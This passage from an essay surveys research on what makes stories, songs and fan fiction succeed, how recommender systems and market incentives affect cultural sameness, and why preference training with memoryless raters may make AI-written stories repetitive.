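Pacing may matter too. Laurino Dos Santos and Berger (2022), in *The Speed of Stories*, report that audiences respond better when a story starts slowly and moves faster towards the end. This may be because viewers need time to learn who the characters are before the plot speeds up.

Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024), in *Narrative reversals and story success*, also study emotional arcs but focus on the turning points. They score 100 overlapping windows of each story with a word list, then use an algorithm to find reversals, where the scores shift from an upward trend to a downward one or vice versa. They record the number of reversals and their average size. One reversal in *Romeo and Juliet* comes when the lovers, after meeting at a ball, discover that their families are enemies.

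The sample has 3,713 films, 19,339 television episodes, 8,663 novels from Project Gutenberg and 1,133 appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe. In all four groups, stories with more and larger reversals did better. The average film had about 14 reversals. After adjustments for budget, genre, length and other features, a film with about three more reversals than average scored 0.085 points higher on IMDb. Novels with a similar increase had about 7 per cent more downloads. The relationship also held among episodes of the same television series, though the effect was only 0.019 points. This makes it less likely that the relationship exists only because good shows happen to have more reversals.

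In a more dramatic comparison, Knight and colleagues find that going from the film with the fewest reversals to the one with the most adds about 1.4 points to the rating, as much as a $40 million increase in budget. But few films are near either extreme. On their own, the number and size of reversals account for about 2 per cent of the variation in film ratings and in novel downloads, and 0.3 per cent in television ratings. The researchers also acknowledge that observational data cannot show that reversals cause success. A skilled writer may produce more reversals along with better jokes and characters.

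For novels, the findings on speed are less consistent. Knight and colleagues found that faster novels had fewer downloads, the opposite of their result for films and television. Piper and Toubia (2023) studied 2,348 books published since 2001 and found that readers prefer those that travel further but more slowly. However, *Semantic Novelty at Scale* (2026), which covers 28,606 books from before 1920, reports a modest positive correlation of 0.19 between its own measure of speed and readership. It also shows that book length can distort such results. The correlation between circuitousness and readership fell from 0.41 to 0.11 after an adjustment for length, because longer books are much more circuitous.

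The evidence thus links success to movement of some kind more than to any particular plot shape. This allows for variety, because two stories can each have fifteen reversals and otherwise be completely different. But if producers learn that reversals hold an audience, they may all add more, as the makers of microdramas already do. Their stories would then grow more alike in rhythm, even if one was about a secret heiress and another about a werewolf.

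### How alike are novels in the same genre?

None of these studies measures whether successful stories have become more similar, and there seems to be no adequate study of similarity among bestsellers over several decades. Knight and colleagues adjust for a film's year or a novelist's decade of birth, but only to remove the effects of time. *Semantic Novelty at Scale* includes a historical analysis, but it measures variety within each book rather than similarity between books, and all its books are more than a century old.

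A comparison of recent genres at least shows how far apart groups of novels are, and how tightly each group clusters. Johnson (2025), in *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction*, uses CONLIT, a dataset of English-language books from 2001 to 2021. The sample has 208 romances, 231 mysteries, 222 science fiction novels and 191 literary novels that won or were shortlisted for major prizes. These are some of the averages:

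| Feature | Romance | Mystery | Science fiction | Literary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named characters who appear more than five times | 28 | 48 | 53 | 49 |
| Protagonist's share of all character mentions | 31% | 23% | 24% | 21% |
| Words per sentence | 13.4 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| Speed | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| Circuitousness | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Romance is the most distinctive of the three popular genres. Its novels have fewer characters and spend more of their time on the protagonist, as one would expect of stories about a couple. Their endings are also the furthest in meaning from their beginnings. Mysteries are the most circuitous, probably because the detective keeps going back over the crime.

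Johnson finds that literary novels have longer sentences than genre fiction, are harder to read and have more linear narratives, but are not significantly slower. This contradicts the common idea that popular fiction tells simple stories quickly while literary fiction tells complicated ones slowly. Literary and genre fiction differ more in style than in content, whereas romance, mystery and science fiction differ from one another more in content than in style.

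Johnson takes the clear differences between genres as a sign that genre fiction is formulaic. These differences show that each genre has conventions, but genres can differ greatly on average even when the novels within each one vary a great deal. The better evidence about sameness is a less prominent set of figures, the average distance of each category's novels from the category's centre, based on the meanings of their words. A smaller distance means the novels are more alike. The distance is 0.0050 for both romance and mystery, 0.0055 for literary fiction and 0.0062 for science fiction.

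On this measure, the romances are only slightly more alike than the prize-listed literary novels, and the science fiction novels are less alike than either. The romances came from an Amazon bestseller list, so they are a reasonable sample of what a large market selects. If market approval produced far more sameness than jury approval, the gap should be bigger. But the measure averages the meanings of all the words in a book and ignores their order. Two novels with the same vocabulary would count as identical even if the couple married at the end of one and separated at the end of the other.

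## Do audiences reward the familiar or the new?

If readers always preferred the story most like the ones they already know, authors who departed from the usual pattern would lose readers to those who followed it, and each genre would eventually be reduced to one formula.

If readers tire of repetition, a successful formula gets copied until they are bored with it, and whoever tries something else picks up the audience. Selection then produces one fashion after another. This doesn't guarantee variety at any one time, because authors can all follow the same fashion. If romance heroes are all dukes in one decade and all billionaires in the next, the genre has changed, but two romances published in the same month are as alike as before.

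Many psychologists expect people to like moderate novelty best. This "balance theory" also predicts that fashions will keep changing, because a moderately novel story is no longer novel once every author has written it.

### Fan fiction

In *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online*, Jing, DeDeo and colleagues (2019) tested these ideas on fan fiction, stories that fans write about characters from existing books, films and series. They downloaded 671,908 stories by 124,305 authors from the website Archive of Our Own. The stories belong to 23 fandoms, each built around one source, such as Harry Potter or the Marvel comics. Because fan fiction is free and hardly anyone advertises it, price and marketing can't explain which stories succeed. The site counts hits, the number of times people open a story, separately from kudos, which readers leave when they like one.

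To measure novelty, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each story as a mixture of those groups. They averaged the mixtures of all the stories in the same fandom from the previous six months, and counted a story as more novel the further it was from that average. The formula is

novelty = ½ D(story, midpoint) + ½ D(average, midpoint).

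The midpoint is the mixture halfway between the story and the average. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one mixture differs from another. Suppose a fandom had only two topics, courtship and combat, and its average story was half of each. With base-2 logarithms, a story that was 80 per cent courtship would score about 0.07, and one with no combat would score about 0.31.

Hits, kudos, comments and bookmarks all fell as novelty rose. After adjustments for fandom, number of chapters, popular character pairings and other features, a story that scored 0.1 higher on novelty had about 11.8 per cent fewer kudos. This result is close to the first prediction and contradicts the balance theory, in which success peaks at moderate novelty.

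By contrast, the most novel quarter of stories earned more kudos per hit than the least novel quarter, and in the regressions this ratio was highest at moderate novelty. Jing and colleagues conclude that familiarity gets people to open a story and novelty helps them enjoy it. The first version of their paper was titled *Sameness Attracts, Novelty Disturbs, but Outliers Flourish in Fanfiction Online*, so they apparently came to see novelty more favorably.

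The finding about readership is more reliable than the one about enjoyment. When the researchers measured novelty from individual words instead of topics, readership still fell as novelty rose, but kudos per hit had two peaks, one at low novelty and one at high. The ratio is also hard to interpret because a reader who returns for every chapter of a long serial adds a hit each time but can leave kudos only once. Long serials therefore have low ratios, and they also tended to be less novel. The researchers adjusted for the number of chapters, which should remove much of this problem but perhaps not all.

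Hits also have a limitation, because people use a story's title, summary and tags to decide whether to open it. A strange story with an ordinary summary might get plenty of hits.

Readership turned up again among the most novel stories, against the downward trend, although the estimates there are very uncertain. Jing and colleagues describe two highly novel works, as examples of novelty rather than success. One, in the top 0.1 per cent of the collection for novelty, consists of the sentence "I am Groot" 437 times, which is all that the Marvel character Groot usually says. Despite its repetition, it counts as novel because hardly any other story resembles it. The other tells a Sherlock Holmes story entirely in text messages.

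The outliers matter because a type of story can be less popular on average and still produce hits. Suppose ten familiar stories get 100 kudos each, while nine of ten unusual ones get 20 and the tenth gets 500. The unusual stories average 68, so a publisher who judged them as a group would stop buying them. An archive that accepts everything keeps the story with 500 kudos, and other fans can then imitate it. New formulas could keep appearing this way even though most experiments fail.

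It is unclear how far this applies outside fan fiction. Fan fiction readers come looking for characters they already love, so they may be unusually fond of the familiar. Jing and colleagues also note that these readers are disproportionately young and female and mostly from English-speaking countries.

### Hit songs

In music, the familiar seems to do worse. In *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, Askin and Mauskapf (2017) studied nearly 27,000 songs that appeared on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1958 and 2016. They used software descriptions of each song's sound, including its key, tempo, energy and "danceability", to calculate how typical it was, then compared this with how high it climbed and how long it stayed on the chart. They accounted for the artist's familiarity, the genre and music industry support. Highly typical songs did worse, and songs that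 differed somewhat from their contemporaries were more likely to reach the top. But the difference can't be too great, as Askin explains in INSEAD Knowledge, because the biggest hits still bear some similarity to other popular songs.

Berger and Packard (2018) asked a similar question about lyrics in *Atypicality and Cultural Success*. They used a topic model to measure how far each song's lyrics were from its genre's average, then used a regression to relate that distance to the song's place in Billboard's digital download rankings. In the published version, *Are Atypical Things More Popular?*, they report that songs with more unusual lyrics were more popular. The relationship was weaker in dance music, where words matter less, and in pop, where they argue that being different matters less.

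The benefit came from unusual topics. The researchers measured linguistic style from small words such as prepositions and conjunctions and found that it was not related to success, according to the Association for Psychological Science. So listeners may enjoy hearing about an unfamiliar subject in ordinary English.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the fan-fiction study, because every song on the Hot 100 is already a hit. Suppose musicians release 1,000 typical songs and 1,000 unusual ones. A hundred of the typical songs reach the chart, and ten of those reach the top ten. Only twenty of the unusual songs reach the chart, but five of those reach the top ten. A researcher who looks only at the chart will find that unusual songs do better, since 25 per cent of those on the chart reach the top ten, compared with 10 per cent of the typical ones. But a songwriter releasing a new song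 would have twice the chance of reaching the top ten with a typical one. Archive of Our Own includes unpopular stories as well as popular ones, so the fan-fiction study is less exposed to this problem. Familiarity may help a song get noticed and difference may help it afterwards, much as with hits and kudos.

All three studies are observational, like the studies of plot shapes, so something else could explain both the novelty and the success. For instance, a record company may spend more on a song that stands out. Popular songs also become more popular because they are already popular. Askin and Mauskapf describe online experiments by Matthew Salganik and colleagues with an artificial music market, in which social influence had an outsized effect on which songs succeeded, although song quality also mattered. A song's final place on a chart may therefore depend heavily on who happened to hear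 it first.

Kim and Askin (2024) find that new musical genres are more likely to appear when the songs on the market are varied along one dimension and uniform along another. If that is right, some sameness may be normal shortly before a new genre appears.

### How readers selected the clue

In the cases so far, audiences have only chosen between more and less familiar works. Their choices can also establish a device that hardly any writers were using. The literary historian Franco Moretti argues in "The Slaughterhouse of Literature" (2000) that this happened with clues in detective stories.

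Moretti observes that readers have forgotten at least 99.5 per cent of nineteenth-century British novels. He thinks most of them failed in the market long before professors drew up reading lists. When readers bought a book and told their friends, publishers kept it in print, and small early advantages became enormous. This process doesn't explain why readers chose Arthur Conan Doyle over his many rivals in the first place, but Moretti suggests it was because they liked the clues in his stories.

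Franco Moretti and a graduate class sorted about twenty detective stories from Conan Doyle's time by asking in turn whether each story had clues, whether the solution depended on them, whether the reader could see them before the detective explained everything, and whether the reader could work out what they meant. According to Habjan's summary in *The Bestseller as the Black Box of Distant Reading*, the stories that got further through these questions were more popular. Many of the forgotten rivals had no clues, or had clues with no purpose, as in one story where the hero works out the clues, forgets them, and is nearly killed.

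Conan Doyle did not fully understand how to use clues either. About half the stories in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* lack clues that the reader can see, and at most four have clues that a reader could decode. Moretti argues that Conan Doyle wanted clues to show off Holmes's genius, and a reader who could solve the case would make Holmes less impressive. On this account, Conan Doyle stumbled on a new kind of puzzle, and readers rewarded it. Approval can therefore do more than reinforce what is already common, but only if a writer first produces something new, even by accident.

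The evidence that clues gave stories a large advantage is fairly weak. Moretti later read 108 mysteries from the 1890s in the *Strand*, the magazine that published Holmes. If clues had helped that much, stories without them should have become rarer, but they didn't and may even have become more common. Moretti suspects that established writers couldn't change their habits, so clues didn't catch on until Agatha Christie's generation. The Chinese web novelists in Zhong's study were also slow to adopt the keywords of superstar books.

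Moretti also accepted a student's objection that anyone who searches forgotten stories for clues, the device that made Conan Doyle famous, will mostly find worse uses of the device and may miss what else those stories did well. In *Sheer Luck, Holmes?* (2016), Downes gives more of the credit for Conan Doyle's success to readers' relationship with the detective. Because Conan Doyle was the only overwhelming winner, it is very hard to tell whether readers chose his stories for the clues or for Holmes.

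### Boredom as the engine of change

The psychologist Colin Martindale based a theory of art on habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. In his 1990 book, *The Clockwork Muse*, he describes it as "the single force that has pushed art always in a consistent direction" (quoted in Big Think).

Martindale (1986) argues in *Aesthetic Evolution* that people like moderately stimulating works, but that a work stimulates them less each time they meet it or one very like it. An artist who keeps repeating a success will therefore please the audience less and less, and later artists must make more stimulating work to be liked as much. Louder music and bigger paintings would be more stimulating, but there are practical limits to both. Novelty and unpredictability have more room to grow, so Martindale expects art to become steadily more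 novel and unpredictable over time.

For poets, this first means looking for stranger comparisons within the existing rules, which according to Martindale takes increasingly dreamlike thinking. When that becomes too difficult, they change the rules. French poets used to require that two things joined by the word "like" be alike in some way. Around 1900 they dropped this rule, and Paul Éluard could write that the earth is blue like an orange. "Blue" readily brings "orange" to mind, so in the new style he could produce a startling image without much effort.

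Martindale therefore predicts that dreamlike language will increase while a style lasts and fall when a new one replaces it. He tested this by having a computer count different kinds of words in samples from 109 British poets, and he reports that the results support the theory. A later study, *The laws governing the history of poetry*, covers 170 British poets born between 1290 and 1949 and also reports support for the theory.

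The theory also predicts that an art will change faster the more its audience sees of it, so living-room furniture should change faster than bedroom furniture. Ancient Egyptian painting changed very slowly, and Martindale points out that the Egyptians sealed much of it in tombs, where few people could see it often enough to tire of it.

Romance doesn't fit this prediction well. People who read several romances a month should tire of them first, but they are the genre's best customers. They may tire of replaceable details, such as dukes or baseball players, but never of the happy ending. In that case, boredom would change a formula's details quickly and the basic experience it offers very slowly, which fits Cawelti's view that audiences want originality that intensifies the expected experience.

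The standard objection to theories of this type is that individuals get bored, while art changes over generations. A twenty-year-old has no obvious reason to be tired of the poems that bored her grandparents. Martindale replies that audiences change gradually. Nearly everyone who read French poetry on 2 January 1650 had also been reading it on 1 January, and the few newcomers had to go along with the majority's taste. This is a good reply for a small, stable circle of readers, but it is less convincing for an audience that grows quickly and knows little of what came before, such as first-time users of microdrama apps.

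Martindale also treats politics, religion and economics mostly as noise around the trend that boredom produces. But printing, mass schooling and competition from the novel all arrived during the centuries he studied, and counting words in poems can't show which of these changes, if any, caused the trend. He even argued that art would eventually run out of novelty and die out, which Dickins disputes in *Changes in Art*.

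### Raters who see one request at a time

Martindale's argument depends on people remembering earlier works. In preference training, raters usually judge one request at a time, and the reward model has no record of the language model's other stories. If a story that opens with a lonely lighthouse keeper scores highly, the same opening will score just as highly the thousandth time.

Whether audiences remember earlier stories could change how much variety a storyteller offers. Suppose a storyteller has two openings, A and B. Audiences rate A at 10 and B at 8 when both are fresh, but an opening loses one point for each of the last five stories that used it. A storyteller who always picks the opening with the higher current rating soon settles into a cycle, using A for two-thirds of the stories and B for the rest. If three of the last five stories used A, the scores are 7 for A and 6 for B, so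 the next story uses A. If four of them did, the scores are 6 and 7, so the next story uses B. Raters with no memory of earlier stories give A 10 and B 8 every time, so a storyteller who wants their highest score always uses A.

Both audiences have the same taste in openings. The isolated raters' ratings can favour one opening everywhere even if the raters don't dislike novelty or share the typicality bias that makes some raters favour familiar text. This is a reason to expect more sameness from AI training than from a fiction market, where a bored reader can buy something else.

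The fan-fiction study complicates the comparison. Its readers could remember what they had read in the past six months, yet they still mostly opened familiar stories, so memory makes changing fashions possible but doesn't guarantee them. Fan-fiction readers also choose what to open, while a rater has to look at both answers. The rater's judgement is therefore closer to kudos per hit than to hits, and moderately novel stories did well on kudos per hit. An unusual story might do better in ratings than in clicks, at least the first time a rater sees it.

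Real raters also remember earlier answers. Someone who compares hundreds of answers a week will probably notice the recurring lighthouse keepers. Users notice repeated habits too, and if a developer collects new comparisons from them, their boredom can influence the next round of training. In a long conversation, the request includes what the model wrote earlier, so a rater can mark it down for repeating itself.

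But even a bored rater can choose only between the answers on the screen. The two ChatGPT answers in Lambert's screenshot were very similar, and many pairs from a single model probably are too. Readers in the 1890s could favour stories with clues because only some stories had them. If both answers open with a lighthouse keeper, the rater's choice doesn't show whether anyone wanted one.

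## Do recommender systems make reading and writing more alike?

Readers on a large platform, like raters but to a lesser degree, are limited to the options they are shown, because they mostly choose from what the site puts in front of them. Recommender systems, which rank items for each user by predicted interest, do much of this selecting. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drive about 80 per cent of viewing on Netflix. If these systems sent everyone to the same few works, authors would have a good reason to imitate those works, even if their readers' tastes varied widely.

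The claim that recommenders make culture "more alike" may refer to the variety in one person's reading, in everyone's reading taken together, or in what authors write. These can move in opposite directions, and the first two can do so even if authors write nothing different. Suppose four people each read one book: a romance, a western, a mystery and a horror novel. If a recommender leads all four to read the same fantasy bestseller as well, each person reads two genres instead of one, but the four have more in common, and one book accounts for half of all their reading. Suppose instead that all four used to read a little of everything. If a recommender then gives each of them only their favourite genre, and those favourites differ, each person's reading narrows while the four become less alike.

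### Learning from choices the system shaped

A recommender learns from people's choices, which are partly shaped by its earlier recommendations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared each round, and each user picked one item based on a rough idea of what they would enjoy and how high the item ranked in their list. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an "ideal" one that had exact information about how much each user would enjoy every item.

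The researchers measured the overlap between two users with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users chose divided by the number chosen by at least one of them. If two people have each read ten books and have five in common, the index is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes ought to overlap somewhat, so the researchers measured how far the overlap exceeded what the ideal recommender would produce.

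When a recommender was trained on users' choices only once, halfway through the simulation, users with similar tastes became slightly too alike and then drifted back. When it was retrained every round, the excess overlap kept growing, and users got no extra enjoyment. Ranking by popularity made randomly paired users the most alike. Matching items' attributes to each user's tastes had the smallest effect of the four methods, but users still overlapped more than they should have. The users who enjoyed their choices least were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbour, so the harm may fall mainly on people with unusual tastes. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation with 400 runs of each recommender and got qualitatively similar results.

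The simulated users never get bored and pick something every round even if nothing appeals to them, whereas real users can leave. Still, there is field evidence that real recommenders can get stuck in the way the simulation suggests. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to rest to a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and some of the increase lasted for weeks afterwards.

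Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing too little celebrity content to some people who would have liked it. Those people rarely saw such clips, so they had few chances to show their interest, and the recommendations didn't change. The campaign supplied the missing data, and afterwards the system recommended more related videos. Similarly, a fiction app that never shows someone a western could go years without detecting that they would like one.

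### Experiments on listeners and shoppers

In April 2019 Spotify ran an experiment on 852,937 subscribers in seventeen countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For about half of them, a neural network picked the podcasts using the person's music listening. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of their age group, gender and country. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed what both groups played over two weeks.

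Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week experiment with 1.1 million users, run in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large retailer. The site showed some visitors a panel of products that other people had viewed along with the one on the screen. Others saw a panel based on what people had bought together, and most saw no recommendations.

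The table compares the Spotify results with those for the retailer's purchase-based panel. The Gini coefficient in the last row is 0 when all items are equally popular and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all consumption.

| | Spotify podcasts | Retailer's products |
|---|---|---|
| What the comparison group saw | Popular podcasts | No recommendations |
| Amount consumed | 28.9% more streams per user | 5% more purchases per buyer |
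| Variety in one person's choices | 11.5% lower | About the same or slightly higher |
| Concentration on popular items | Lower: Gini fell from 0.692 to 0.642 | Higher: the top product type's share of purchases rose from 2.2% to 5.6% |

Podcast listeners also became about 6 per cent more different from one another in the categories they played. So on Spotify each person's listening became less varied while the differences between listeners grew, and nearly the reverse happened at the retailer.

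Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the algorithms, the settings and the measures of variety. The comparison groups probably explain much of it too. A list of the most popular podcasts already sends everyone to the same few shows, so almost any personalization will spread listeners out. Shoppers who see no suggestions search on their own, and a panel built from other people's purchases pulls them towards the same products. An experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair fits this explanation. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), its comparison group saw recommendations based on popularity, as Spotify's did, and personalization again made overall sales more varied.

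Like the four people with the fantasy bestseller, the retailer's shoppers explored new kinds of product, but similar shoppers explored the same ones. An earlier study, *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, had shown that recommenders can push each person to new products while often pushing different people to the same ones. Among the retailer's films, the leading genre's share of purchases was 11 percentage points higher with the purchase-based panel, though only 993 people in the whole experiment bought a film.

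Niche products sold more copies with recommendations than without them. They lost market share only because sales of popular products grew even more. Authors' royalties depend on how many copies they sell, not on their market share, so a recommender could make sales more concentrated and still keep a larger number of niche authors in business.

The evidence that recommenders narrow individual tastes is weaker than the 11.5 per cent figure suggests. The average user in Spotify's comparison group streamed 0.077 podcasts, so the figure describes a few first choices by the minority who tried any. Holtz and colleagues also found that the effects quickly shrank or disappeared after the experiment ended. In simulations using data from the music service Last.fm, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that individual variety rose sharply as users adopted recommendations. It changed little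 in simulations using data from Amazon.

Recommenders have also improved since 2013. Aridor and colleagues studied 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender Netflix had at the start, while the other got every improvement the company made during the study. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, but had little effect on the most obscure ones.

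The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, explain this by assuming that a recommender shows people hits when it is unsure. Suppose 100 subscribers would like a certain moderately popular film best, but the system can identify only 50 of them and shows the rest a hit. If a better algorithm identifies 60, ten people switch from the hit to the film. Very obscure films gain little, because the system has few viewers to learn from and few people would like them best. On this account, poor prediction causes some of the sameness in what people watch, so better prediction should reduce it.

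There is less evidence about books. Lee and Hosanagar found that sales of individual products became more concentrated in every department of the store, including one that combined films, music and books. Goodreads, a site where people record and rate what they read, ran for several years before it introduced recommendations in 2011. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) found no clear change in variety around that time, but genre variety fell gradually after 2012. Recommendations are not very prominent on Goodreads, so they may have had little to do with either result.

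None of these measures would detect two novels becoming more alike. If two people each read a different romance about a billionaire, their Jaccard index is 0. Spotify's category tags are only a little better, since thirteen tags covered all the podcasts on the service.

### What a hit reveals about taste

Many sites also show how popular each item is, and this alone can change what becomes popular. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the artificial music market experiment that Askin and Mauskapf discuss. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no download counts. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

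The counts widened the gap between hits and flops and made hits harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds. The songs that people liked best without seeing any counts still rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose two songs are equally good, one fast and one slow, and every listener downloads whichever is ahead. The first listener's choice then settles the result. Across eight worlds, the fast song should win about four times. But a music executive sees only one world, and if the fast song is a huge hit there, the executive may well conclude that the public loves fast songs.

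The features of a single hit are therefore weak evidence of what people want. Studies of thousands of works, such as those on plot reversals, are more reliable because luck should mostly average out. Luck would still weaken the correlations, which may be one reason they are so small. But the averages become misleading if producers copy lucky hits. Once the executive has commissioned a hundred fast songs, some of them will succeed, and fast songs will become a formula even if listeners don't particularly prefer them. Zhong's web novelists showed little sign of copying hits so readily.

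Showing people what is popular can also help niche products. Aridor and colleagues cite research by Tucker and Zhang, who found that it could do so when people's tastes differed, but that it strengthened the biggest sellers when tastes were similar.

### Why rivals may make the same thing

Producers can end up making the same thing even when they know exactly what everyone wants. The economist Peter Steiner analysed this problem for American radio in 1952. In a small example of the same problem, 78 of 100 television viewers will watch only type A programmes, the other 22 will watch only type B, and channels that show the same type split its audience equally.

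Suppose 78 of 100 viewers will watch only A and the other 22 will watch only B. Three rival channels will all show A, because each gets 26 viewers that way and would get only 22 by switching to B. The 22 viewers who want B then have nothing to watch. A fourth channel will show B, because it would get 22 viewers instead of the 19.5 it would get by showing A. If one company owned all three original channels, it would gain nothing by showing A on more than one of them, so it would show B on another and reach all 100 viewers.

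With many producers, the example no longer leaves the minority audience unserved. A hundred channels would split into about 78 showing A and 22 showing B, in proportion to the audience. A web-fiction site with thousands of authors is closer to this case than to 1950s broadcasting, so competition for the largest audience should not by itself eliminate its minority genres.

The example depends on what people do when they can't get their first choice. Suppose the 22 who prefer B would watch A rather than switch off. Four channels showing A would now get 25 viewers each, so B would not be worth making until there was a fifth channel. A single owner would no longer have a reason to make B, because A alone would reach everybody. A company whose chatbot has one default style is in much the same position if people who would prefer another style keep using it anyway.

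### Models of creators who respond to recommendations

The channels in that example have only two options, and every programme of a given type is equally good. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, drop both restrictions. They represent each user and each work as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each attribute that users might care about. If the attributes are romance and suspense, a novel at (3, 1) has a lot of romance and a little suspense, and a reader at (1, 0) cares only about romance. The model multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, so this reader values the novel at 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3. A novel's genre is the direction of its vector, and its quality is the vector's length.

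The platform recommends to each user the work they would value most. Each producer makes one work and tries to maximize

profit = number of users who receive the work − quality^β.

The exponent β sets how steeply costs rise with quality, and it largely determines whether producers specialize. For example, one reader might want only romance and another only suspense. A pure romance at (1, 0) has a quality of 1 and costs 1, as does a pure thriller at (0, 1). A romantic thriller at (1, 1) would please each reader as much as the specialized book does. Its quality, the length of its vector, is √2, or about 1.41. If β is 1, the romantic thriller costs 1.41, less than the 2 that the separate books cost together. If β is 4, it costs 4. The costs are equal when β is 2, which is also the highest value at which the model has an equilibrium where everybody writes in the same genre and no producer gains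 by changing course. Above that value, producers must specialize.

Similar tastes make sameness more likely, because one work can then please everyone with little extra effort. Unlike in the television example, whether producers specialize doesn't depend on how many there are. If everyone works in one genre, competition drives profits to zero, but producers who specialize in different genres can make money because they face less competition. It is hard to say what β would be for novels. A book that is superb as both a romance and a thriller is presumably much harder to write than two books that each do one thing well, which would favour specialization.

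In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) assume that producers also care how much people engage with a work once they see it. They prove that in any equilibrium of their model, each producer concentrates on a single feature. Whether all producers pick the same feature depends on how precisely the platform matches works to people.

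The example of the 78 viewers who like A and the 22 who like B shows why. Suppose 100 producers each make one programme and the platform shows each viewer one of them at random. A producer of A will engage 0.78 viewers on average and a producer of B 0.22, so all 100 make A. If the platform instead shows people only programmes they like, the first producer to switch to B gets all 22 neglected viewers. Acharya and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of producers based on data about people's tastes in films, music and rented clothes. More random recommendations made content more similar and left both producers and users worse off.

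This seems to conflict with the sleep campaign, in which showing people unfamiliar videos helped reveal what they liked. But in both mathematical models, the platform already has accurate information about everyone's tastes. An unexpected recommendation adds nothing to that information, so randomness only wastes viewers' time and rewards works with broad appeal. Real platforms have to estimate people's tastes, so the theoretical case for specialization is strongest where recommenders predict well. Chaney and colleagues' simulation is a reminder that recommenders may not predict well.

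Lucherini and colleagues added creators to that simulation. Each began by making items of every kind, then shifted towards whatever users had recently chosen. On average, creators' ranges narrowed over time under all the recommenders, even the random one. Recommending by popularity or by what a user's friends liked narrowed them most. As the researchers point out, this does not show that creators became more alike, since each could have narrowed to a different speciality. They also describe the opposite possibility, that two creators with separate, loyal audiences might drift towards each other, which a measure that only counts shared items would miss.

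### How real creators have responded

The evidence about real creators is mostly indirect. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite reports that personalized recommendations have led to low-budget films for specific audiences, which is the specialization their model predicts when costs rise steeply. Aridor and colleagues cite one study that found medium-budget films sustainable in the streaming era and another that found moderately popular books overrepresented in online bookshops compared with physical ones. If recommenders keep moving audiences from the biggest hits to the middle, more authors should be able to earn a living without imitating a bestseller.

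Jagadeesan and colleagues also mention musicians who changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment system. This looks more like convergence, since the same incentives apply to a folk singer and a heavy-metal band. The models leave out such incentives because producers in them earn money only by matching somebody's taste. Paying by the page or charging by the chapter affects every genre, so it could push authors towards the same length and the same cliffhangers even while a good recommender helps them find separate audiences. Fiction on such a platform might then cover a wider range of subjects but be structured more uniformly.

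## When does maximizing measured approval produce sameness?

Requiring a storyteller to give everyone the same story can produce sameness, even if the audience's tastes vary widely and the storyteller knows exactly what they are. A platform that pushes every author towards the same cliffhangers doesn't have this restriction, because it can still send different readers to different books.

Suppose a magazine prints one story per issue for three groups of readers, who make up 40, 35 and 25 per cent of its audience. Each group rates its own favourite story 9 out of 10 and the other groups' favourites 3. Everyone rates a fourth story, a compromise, 6.

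| Story | 40% group | 35% group | 25% group | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group's favourite | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Middle group's favourite | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Smallest group's favourite | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The compromise has the highest mean rating. It also wins every head-to-head vote, by 60 to 40 against the largest group's favourite and by more against the other two. The editor should therefore print it, although every reader would prefer something else. Printing three editions, so that each group got its own favourite, would raise the mean rating to 9. Better surveys would not help, because the editor already knows the ratings.

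The result also depends on whether approval is measured by average ratings or head-to-head votes. Suppose everyone rates the compromise 4 instead of 6. It now has the lowest mean of the four stories, but it still wins every head-to-head vote, because at least 60 per cent of readers in each vote rate the other story 3. A vote records which story a reader prefers, but not by how much. Preference training mostly relies on head-to-head judgements, so it could favour a compromise that would lose on average ratings.

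### Paintings and novels made from polls

In the 1990s, the Russian émigré artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid tried to make one picture for a whole country. They had a market-research firm survey Americans about their taste in art, then painted *America's Most Wanted* and *America's Least Wanted* from the results, according to Dia's *Director's Introduction* to the online version of the project. The blog Prison Photography describes the most wanted painting as showing George Washington with three children and a couple of wading deer. The project eventually covered fourteen countries, including Iceland, Kenya and China, as Dia's *Komar & Melamid* shows.

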